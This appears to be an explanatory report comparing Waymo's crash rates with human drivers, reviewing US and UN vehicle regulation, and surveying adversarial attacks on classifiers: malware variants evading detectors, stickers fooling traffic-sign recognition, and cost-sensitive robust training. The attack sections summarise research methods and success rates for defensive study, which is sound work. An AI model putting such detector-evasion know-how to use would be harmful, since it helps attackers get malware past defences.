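In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. It covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June. The table gives crashes per million miles. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

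| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The first result compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The company says it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

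Waymo's researchers produced these figures, which is a clear conflict of interest, but the company publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can check them. It follows the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles.

The IIHS study is more independent, although it is a preprint and also relies on Waymo's mileage. Companies have to report very minor contacts that most drivers would never report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 64 crashes in Waymo's driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than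 the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%).

The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### Objections to the comparison

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. The figures differ because Waymo adjusts for crashes not reported to the police and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police data from the wider urban area. Both choices are defensible.

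A comparison deliberately harsh on Waymo would set its overall rate of 0.67, which includes injuries not reported to the police, against the IIHS human rate of 1.49, which includes only police-reported crashes. This would lower the reduction from 82% to 55%. The periods and cities do not match exactly, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether there is one.

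Empty cars create another bias, because a car without passengers has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles injured someone, compared with 28% for driverless cars overall and 44% for driverless cars with people inside. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless vehicles. That figure concerns only the severity of crashes that happened, so it doesn't mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

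The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than this group does not make a car safe. A stricter comparison would use sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compares its cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

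The results also apply only to certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive exclusively on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities has much snow. Readers can infer little from it about other companies, since few of them publish their mileage.

Crash records provide some evidence about whether robotaxis cause rear-end collisions by braking unnecessarily. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second result is uncertain, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. If false alarms cause some of these collisions, there are too few to make the overall rate clearly worse than that of human drivers. But Waymo's advantage is smaller here than in other crashes. In Waymo's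 own data, its cars were in front-to-rear collisions 48% less often than human drivers, and in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections 96% less often.

Jang also checked for the effects of braking by comparing how often vehicles were stationary in rear-end crashes. The figure was 52% for driverless cars and 65% for human-driven vehicles, so the data do not suggest that driverless cars were unusually likely to be hit after stopping. This is weak evidence about sudden braking, because a car hit while still slowing down does not count as stationary.

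The comparison leaves out some of the harm false alarms cause. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so it excludes a crash in which one of its cars stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide with each other. Waymo says police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so including these crashes would be unfair to its cars. Neither set of figures includes cases where a stationary robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

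### A repeated failure behind a good average

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and much worse in one situation. Suppose its cars meet a loading school bus 200 times per million miles and wrongly pass it 5% of the time, and that one in 1,000 of these violations injures a child. This adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, or about three injured children over 271 million miles. If the fleet's other crashes matched Waymo's, its total rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68, still 82% below the human rate. But if human drivers wrongly passed only 0.5% of these buses, the fleet would be ten times as dangerous to the children getting on or off them.

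Violations that injure nobody do not affect a crash rate. Waymo linked no collisions to the software fault behind its 2025 school bus recall, so the fault would not show up in the crash comparison. Pooling data over several years also hides short-lived faults, because a bad release that runs for two months contributes only a small share of the miles.

A human driver who misunderstands the rules for school buses endangers people along one route, but a software release can introduce the same mistake in thousands of cars in a day, much as a bad antivirus update can affect thousands of computers. The company can also correct the whole fleet quickly if it notices the problem and understands the cause.

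Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study finding that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a reasonable argument against banning a fleet because of one rare fault, but a poor one for leaving the fault in place, since the company can usually fix the software or avoid the situations that trigger it and keep most of the benefit.

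### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

Under US law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and fix the defect free of charge, even if the vehicle is safe on average. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update.

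No federal standard yet requires a driverless car to show that it can recognise a pedestrian or stop for a school bus. States decide whether and on what terms driverless cars may operate, and some, including California, require permits. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how these cars behave. NHTSA plans to start by seeking public comment on how to measure their performance, and expects eventually to require objective, repeatable tests. Such tests can establish basic competence, but a company can prepare for a fixed set of scenarios, and that set will not cover rare situations.

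Other changes have moved faster. They mostly remove equipment requirements written for human drivers:

- In June, the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, according to Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*.
- In July, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, as Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported.
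- In October, NHTSA proposed removing manual lighting controls from cars without a steering wheel and allowing optional cyan lamps to identify automated vehicles. Comments were due by 25 November, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

These measures don't test how well the software drives, though they may be sensible, since a brake pedal is of little use in a car without a driver.

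Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows that self-certification can allow vehicles onto the road before a regulator has resolved its doubts. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the car's certification in September. By 25 October, the site had counted 463 Cybercabs in Texas's register of automated vehicles.

This approach makes data from public roads especially important. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, and a clear distinction between driverless and supervised driving. Without this information, regulators can count a company's crashes but can't tell whether its crash rate is high.

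Without using mileage, Jang found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. This could mean that driverless cars are good at avoiding these crashes, or that they have more crashes of other kinds. The federal records are also easy to misread. Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023, described driverless operation differently, so a researcher who selects only reports with no listed operator gets almost only Waymo crashes.

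### Type approval in Europe and the new UN rules

European countries use *type approval*, in which a public authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially only for up to 1,500 vehicles per type a year. National traffic laws still affect where these vehicles may drive.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it requires manufacturers to present a safety case and to have a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks.

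The regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months from the notice to object. The EU is a party to the agreement behind the regulation, so it could use the rules in its own approval system once they are in force.

The United States is not a party to that agreement, but it takes part in a parallel one designed to include countries that use self-certification. The forum adopted a similar text under this second agreement, and each country has to put that text into its own law before it binds manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the text calls for virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

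Monitoring matters because approval before launch would not have caught a fault like Waymo's school bus error, which a later software update introduced. A regulator that relies on safety cases also needs enough expertise to find gaps in an argument written by the company that knows the system best. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning that would need continued refinement.

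## When an attacker chooses the input

A measured error rate predicts future errors only if future inputs resemble those in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of malware. If criminals send 10,000 unrelated malicious files to 10,000 computers, about 100 files get through. But one criminal could prepare variants of a single file and try them on a private copy of the detector. If each variant independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the criminal would have a 63% chance of finding one that does after 100 variants and a 95% chance after 300. The criminal could then send that variant to all 10,000 computers, and the detector would miss every copy until the vendor noticed.

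The average miss rate still affects how much work the attacker has to do. Cutting it to 0.1% would raise the number of variants needed for a 95% chance that at least one evades detection from about 300 to about 3,000. That would slow down an attacker who makes each variant by hand, but not one who automates the job. These counts assume independent variants, which real ones are not, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts may need far fewer.

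A car's average error rate remains a reasonable forecast for ordinary pedestrians, but not if somebody deliberately alters what the car sees.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack in terms of the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the system, the changes they can make, and whether the attacker or defender moves first.

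Some attackers need one particular error, such as a malware author who wants the detector to label a malicious file as clean. Others accept any error or look for the highest-cost one. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, tested this last kind of attack on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They treated 100 categories as sensitive and assigned a cost of 200 to labelling a sensitive item as an ordinary one, 5 to the reverse, and 1 or 2 to other mistakes.

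The study compared three attacks on the same classifier. The first pushed each image towards a wrong label chosen at random, and the second towards a wrong label chosen for its high cost. The third raised the minimum expected cost across all labels. The classifier chose either the most likely label or, as Elkan's rule recommends, the label with the lowest expected cost.

| Attack | Accuracy, most likely label | Average cost | Accuracy, cheapest label | Average cost |
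|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random wrong label | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly wrong label | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Higher expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The third attack caused the fewest errors but did the most harm, so a defender who tracked only accuracy would have ranked it as the mildest. Choosing the lowest-cost label reduced the average cost of that attack by three quarters but caused more errors overall. The costs were arbitrary, so the size of these effects would differ in a real application.

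Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows how the model works internally. In a *black-box* attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the output, which may be a detailed score or just a verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. For instance, some assume that a white-box attacker has the training data, and others do not.

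The limits on an attacker range from allowing only changes that no human could notice to allowing any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues place malware between these extremes, because attackers can write any program that does its job. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example.

The order of moves matters because a defender who sees an attack first can train on examples of it, while an attacker who sees the detector first can adapt to it. In malware detection the two sides take turns, so responding quickly helps even if the malware fooled the detector at first, as Bad Rabbit did.

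Researchers often summarise a model's resistance to attack by its *robust error*, the share of test cases that an allowed change could get misclassified. If $x$ is a test case, $y$ its true class, $f$ the classifier and $\delta$ the change, this is

$$\Pr\left[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some allowed } \delta\right].$$

Robust error measures how often a classifier fails under the worst allowed change to each case, but it is still an average over cases, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. A malware author can choose which program to start from. If the robust error is 5%, an author with 59 unrelated malicious programs has a 95% chance that at least one can get through after an allowed change. Robust error also counts all mistakes equally unless they are weighted by the harm they do, as Zhang and Evans proposed.

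Measured values are often too low as well, because testers usually count the successes of one particular attack, and a better attack might have worked where that one failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Those defences had stopped the standard attacks mainly by making damaging changes harder to find, but the changes still existed.

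### An altered program still has to work

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph. A program may stop running if a single instruction changes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically with the tools available.
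- The altered program must still do what the original did. No general method can prove this for every program, so the attacker has to check it with tests.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any processing that happens before classification. An attacker might add permissions that an app never uses, for example, but a defender could detect unused permissions and ignore them.

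Many experiments avoid these difficulties by altering only the list of features that the model receives. The altered list may not correspond to any working program. For example, a file that is smaller than the original but contains hundreds of extra strings might fool the model, but the attacker may be unable to shrink the file while adding to it.

Pierazzi and colleagues express the gap mathematically. Let $\varphi(z)$ be the features of a program $z$, and let $\delta$ be the change in features that the attacker wants. After a real modification $T$, the features are

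$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z)+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ represents side effects. Adding one function to a program may also require supporting code, for instance, which changes other features. The attacker often can't predict $\eta$, and it may make the program look either more or less suspicious.

A working attack can therefore exist only if some allowed change to the features fools the model, so a proof that no such change exists would also rule out attacks with real programs. But a change that fools the model does not guarantee a working attack, so a high robust error on feature lists may overstate the danger.

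Attacks were still practical under these constraints in the paper's experiment. Using a data set of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered malicious apps, in a few minutes each on average, that evaded a well-known research detector and a version of it designed to resist attack. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. But both detectors examined apps without running them, so the experiment does not show that the altered malware would have escaped a product that also monitors behaviour.

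### Retraining and adversarial training

A detector has to cope with both concept drift and deliberate evasion. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against both on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious.

The attack software learns by trial and error which changes to make to the malware, from a fixed set designed to leave its behaviour intact. It is trained on a substitute detector and then attacks the real target, which returns only a verdict. With up to 20 submissions per app, it evaded the target 78.8% of the time on average across seven types of detector, three sets of features and many substitutes. When the substitute was the same type as the target and used the same features, it succeeded 96.6% of the time and needed an average of 3.6 submissions.

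These rates cover only malware that every detector caught in its original form. They do not include malware that would have got through unaltered.

The researchers then compared several defences over three years. The table gives the average F1 score on ordinary apps and the success rates of two attackers, one trained with full access to the detector and one that received only its verdicts.

| Defence | F1 score | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
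|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining on new and altered apps | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining on 400 new apps that the detector was uncertain about nearly doubled the F1 score. That was less than half of what the detectors had lost to drift since their first month, when they averaged 0.804. Retraining barely affected the attackers, because the new apps did not include examples of their alterations.

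*Adversarial training* adds examples of attacks to the training data. In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against the detector, collected the altered apps that got through, and retrained the detector on them. This almost eliminated successful attacks but did little to counter drift. It also lowered the average F1 score in the first month from 0.804 to 0.748. Before adopting the method, a vendor would need to know whether the extra errors were misses or false alarms, which the F1 score does not distinguish.

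When the researchers retrained these hardened detectors on ordinary new apps, the F1 score recovered but attack success rose to about 20%. The last method in the table generated altered versions of each month's new malware and included them in the update, which kept attack success below 1% and the F1 score within 0.008 of the best.

That last figure applies only to attackers with fixed strategies, which McFadden and colleagues trained at the start of the three years and did not update as the detectors changed. In a separate test of the hardened detectors, attackers with full access succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and 18.2% against the weakest detector. An older attack method averaged 16.3% and reached 51.2% against one detector.

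Hardened detectors were also vulnerable to unfamiliar changes. McFadden and colleagues used half of the available changes for adversarial training. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker used the same half, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker used the other half. A defender therefore has to keep looking for new kinds of changes as well as new malware.

A detector with an F1 score of 0.49 would be easy to get past even if only 0.6% of attacks on it succeeded. If its precision and recall were both 49%, it would miss 51 of every 100 unaltered malicious apps. Altering the other 49 to evade it would add less than one more miss on average. An attacker would do better to send new malware and see what gets through than to alter the apps the detector catches.

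### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known attack on driving systems, Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that stickers on a real stop sign could make image-recognition models fail. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack's success rate was 63.5% on the model the stickers were designed for but 18.9% on a different one. This gap matters because carmakers don't publish their models, so an attacker normally has to design the stickers using a substitute.

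Wang and colleagues tested how well such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three published methods of hiding signs, including the one from 2018, and used two publicly available models to design the stickers. They drove four recent cars from popular brands past the altered signs. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model.

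In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly in all three runs. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, the attack worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on systems other than the model used to design them. One of the three methods had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here.

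Three runs are too few to show that a particular attack fails. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16. The 84 failures together are better evidence that attacks rarely carry over from one system to another. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, and the vulnerable car was from one of the best-selling brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

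The tests took place at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons, in an empty rooftop car park. They measured only whether the dashboard displayed the sign, so they do not show whether any car would have driven through a junction. In cars like these, a human driver is also responsible for seeing the sign, and may still see it when stickers prevent the software from recognising it.

### Memory, maps and other sensors

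Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each of the four cars for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a probability $s$ of succeeding at each. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success are

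$$\text{hiding: } s^n \qquad\qquad \text{faking: } 1-(1-s)^n.$$

Over ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has only a 35% chance of succeeding overall. A faking attack that works 10% of the time at each chance has a 65% chance. Wang and colleagues calculated that the success rates of some published hiding attacks would fall from roughly 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less against a car with this kind of memory, even if the attacker knew the model.

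Successive chances are not really independent, because the car sees the same stickers each time. This may be why every combination in the tests either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks, while the vulnerable car had it.

Memory therefore reduces misses but prolongs false alarms. Forgetting a real stop sign could lead to a collision, whereas remembering a fake one usually causes an unnecessary stop. The trade-off is reasonable if unnecessary stops are much less harmful than misses, though stopping for a fake sign on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash.

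Combining a map with a camera involves a similar choice. If a car stops whenever either one shows a stop sign, stickers cannot hide a sign that is on the map, but a fake sign needs to fool only the camera. If the car stops only when both show a sign, it will ignore fake signs at unmapped places, but also real temporary signs at roadworks. An out-of-date map can cause errors without any attacker.

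Lidar and radar help more with some attacks than others. Stickers don't change a sign's shape or position, so lidar should still detect a panel beside the road, but the car may need the camera to tell what the sign means. A pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera is less useful against a car with lidar, because the car only needs to detect something solid in its path. Other researchers have attacked lidar and radar directly, so adding sensors makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

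The planner can also limit the harm. A car that slows at every junction and checks for crossing traffic may avoid a collision even if it misses the sign. Robotaxis combine maps, several sensors and a planner, so the results from four dashboard displays are a poor guide to how often stickers would make a robotaxi drive dangerously.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Gilmer and colleagues object that researchers have studied attacks that few criminals would choose. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down. Either would take less skill than designing stickers, and would work in any light, from any angle and on any car. They add that stop signs also blow over in the wind, and that pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A driving system has to handle these situations too. Making a classifier resist tiny changes would not be worthwhile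 if it then recognised ordinary signs less well.

They make a similar point about malware. Some defence papers assume that an attacker starts with a randomly chosen malicious file and changes only a few features. Real malware authors have no reason to accept either limit, and some already write programs that encrypt their contents and change their own code.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. A *gradient* indicates how a small change in each part of an input would affect a model's score, and many published attacks use it to choose what to change. The researchers found no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

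They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from one month in 2022, which imitated real websites to steal passwords. A commercial detector had been unable to classify any of them with confidence. The vast majority differed from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks that have been known for decades.

A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector suggests why simple methods are popular. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might prefer to use more queries and finish sooner. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

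Some systems are also built in ways that hinder an attacker. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, some of which do not use machine learning, and it does not return an immediate verdict. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that monitors networks for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the software's gradients, and its designers did not intend them to query it.

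One argument for worst-case tests is that a weakness exists regardless of how someone finds it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes they could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

McFadden and colleagues' experiments provide some support for this. Software that had learned which changes to make evaded the detectors 78.8% of the time, while an attacker that chose at random from the same set of changes still evaded them 59.4% of the time. For these detectors, much of the danger came from an attacker having any workable set of changes.

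The absence of recorded attacks is also hard to interpret, because one cannot tell from a malicious file whether its author used a gradient, a random search or experience. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients even though no one can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods.

### Malware evasion is routine

Malware authors have a financial motive and try to evade detectors, whether or not they use gradients. Joyce and colleagues' hard cases show that evasion or luck can defeat every product on VirusTotal at once. Unlike Facebook's spam filter, antivirus software on a customer's computer usually gives a quick verdict, and an attacker can install the same software.

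The objection about realism is therefore mainly an argument for better tests. A useful test would let the attacker submit a limited number of files, see only the detector's verdicts, and make substantial changes that keep the malware working. Testing against simple tricks matters as much as testing against sophisticated ones, since a criminal will usually try the simple ones first. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is also worth having, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, because such attackers are more common.

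White-box tests, in which the attacker knows everything about the detector, have a narrower use. A detector that resists such an attacker across a realistic range of changes should also resist one who knows less. Failing the test is less informative, because few criminals have that much access and other defences may stop the malware after it runs. For example, MalConv's attack score of 0.18 in EXE-Bench is a good reason not to rely on MalConv alone, but a company can't use the score to predict how many infections it will have.

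### Evidence of attacks on the road

The case for treating altered signs as a present danger is weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident of this kind up to early 2023. Investigators and companies have attributed the crashes and recalls in Tempe, Austin, Dallas and elsewhere to ordinary faults in software, planning and supervision. Stickers would often still be on the sign when investigators arrived, so an attack that caused a serious crash would be easier to recognise than an evasive file. But an attack that only made a car run a stop sign on an empty street could easily go unnoticed.

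Malware authors also have a stronger financial motive, because they can earn money from each infected computer. It is harder to profit from making a stranger's car miss a sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people who want to cause harm or obstruct traffic have simpler methods.

This could change as more cars use the same software. If 200 cars from a vulnerable fleet pass an altered sign each day, one set of stickers gives the attacker 200 chances a day. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier, but that would affect human drivers too, so somebody would probably report it quickly. Stickers that people ignore could stay in place for weeks.

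A developer with limited time should probably begin with missing, covered and misplaced signs, because these occur without an attacker and a car that copes with them is also harder to attack. Tests with deliberately altered signs can follow. They are cheap compared with a recall, and Wang and colleagues found a reliable failure in a popular car using methods that had been public for years. A car's success rate against the worst stickers researchers can design does not measure everyday risk, so it should not be combined with the car's ordinary crash rate. To estimate the expected harm from such attacks, a developer would also need to know how often people attempt them, and nobody has a good figure for that.

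## Robustness requirements that reflect unequal harm

Robust error gives every mistake the same weight. An attack that makes a malware detector block a clean program counts as much as one that gets a malicious program through, although few attackers would gain from the first. Similarly, making a driving system mistake a van for a lorry counts as much as making it fail to detect a pedestrian. A developer who minimises robust error may therefore put much of the effort into preventing mistakes that do little harm. Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix to direct that effort towards the more harmful mistakes.

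### A cost matrix for attacks

Let $C_{jk}$ be the harm done when an attacker gets an input of true class $j$ classified as $k$. The developer sets it to zero for mistakes that don't matter. The method then tries to prove, for each test case, that no allowed change to the input can cause a harmful mistake.

A neural network gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest score. For each wrong class $k$ that would be harmful to pick, Zhang and Evans calculate $J_{jk}(x)$, a lower bound on the true class $j$'s lead over $k$ after any allowed change to $x$. If $J_{jk}(x)\ge 0$, no allowed change can make $k$ score higher than $j$. If $J_{jk}(x)$ is negative, the input may still be safe, because the smallest possible lead can be larger than the bound.

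A case counts as certified if $J_{jk}(x)\ge 0$ for every $k$ with $C_{jk}>0$. The *cost-sensitive robust error* is the share of relevant cases that fail this condition, and the *robust cost* also takes account of how costly each possible mistake is:

$$\text{robust cost}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{k:\,C_{y_ik}>0}C_{y_ik}\,\mathbf{1}\left[J_{y_ik}(x_i)<0\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of case $x_i$, $N_c$ is the number of cases whose class has at least one costly mistake, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

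For malware the matrix can be very simple:

| True class | Classified as harmless | Classified as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 500 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a test has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 clean files. Detector A lacks a certificate for 300 of each, so its ordinary robust error is 30%. Detector B lacks one for 100 malicious and 700 clean files, so its ordinary robust error is 40%. With this matrix, only the malicious files count, so A's robust error is still 30% but B's is 10%. Their robust costs are 150 and 50. B is better at stopping disguised malware, although it ranks lower on the ordinary measure.

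A detector that flagged every file would have a robust cost of zero, so the measure is useless without some limit on false alarms. Zhang and Evans therefore train the network to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}L(f(x_i),y_i)+\alpha\sum_j\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k:\,C_{jk}>0}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{jk}(x_i)}\Big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty $L$ for wrong or unsure predictions on the $N$ unaltered examples. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises weak protection against costly mistakes, averaged over the $N_j$ examples in each class. When a class has only one costly mistake, $C e^{-J}$ equals $e^{-(J-\ln C)}$, so a cost of 500 has the same effect as requiring an extra lead of $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, in the network's scores.

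Raising $\alpha$ lowers robust error but increases errors on unaltered images. In their tests on handwritten digits, Zhang and Evans considered only models that misclassified fewer than 4% of unaltered validation images, and picked the one with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error.

### Results on small images

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.2 for the digits and 2/255 for the photographs. The table compares their method with a network trained to resist all mistakes equally.

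| Mistake to prevent | Robust error, equal weights | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Ordinary error, equal weights | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39% | 3.37% |
| Any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39% | 3.30% |
| Frog classified as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80% | 27.88% |

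The gains were generally larger when fewer types of mistakes were treated as harmful. Each row comes from a separate network trained for that task, so no single network achieved all these results.

A further experiment tested whether ordinary cost-sensitive training, which ignores attacks, would still offer some protection against them. The experiment set the cost of reading a digit as a larger one at the square of the difference, and the cost of reading it as a smaller one at 0.1. Ordinary cost-sensitive training cut the average cost on unaltered images from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197. That is the maximum possible with these costs, so the method could not certify any image against any wrong digit. Training for overall robustness reduced the robust cost to 1.982, and cost-sensitive robust training reduced it to 0.915. A developer who has set the threshold correctly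 for ordinary files still has to deal with attacks separately.

Zhang and Evans call both collections toy datasets and say that neither has an obvious cost matrix tied to a real security problem. Even the best network in the last row of the table misclassified more than a quarter of unaltered photographs. The results show that a network's protection can be concentrated against chosen mistakes, at least when the network is small and the attacker can make only tiny changes.

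### Voting over noisy copies

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority guarantees that the answer will stay the same. If the right class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the most common wrong class gets $p_B$, the answer cannot change within a distance of

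$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

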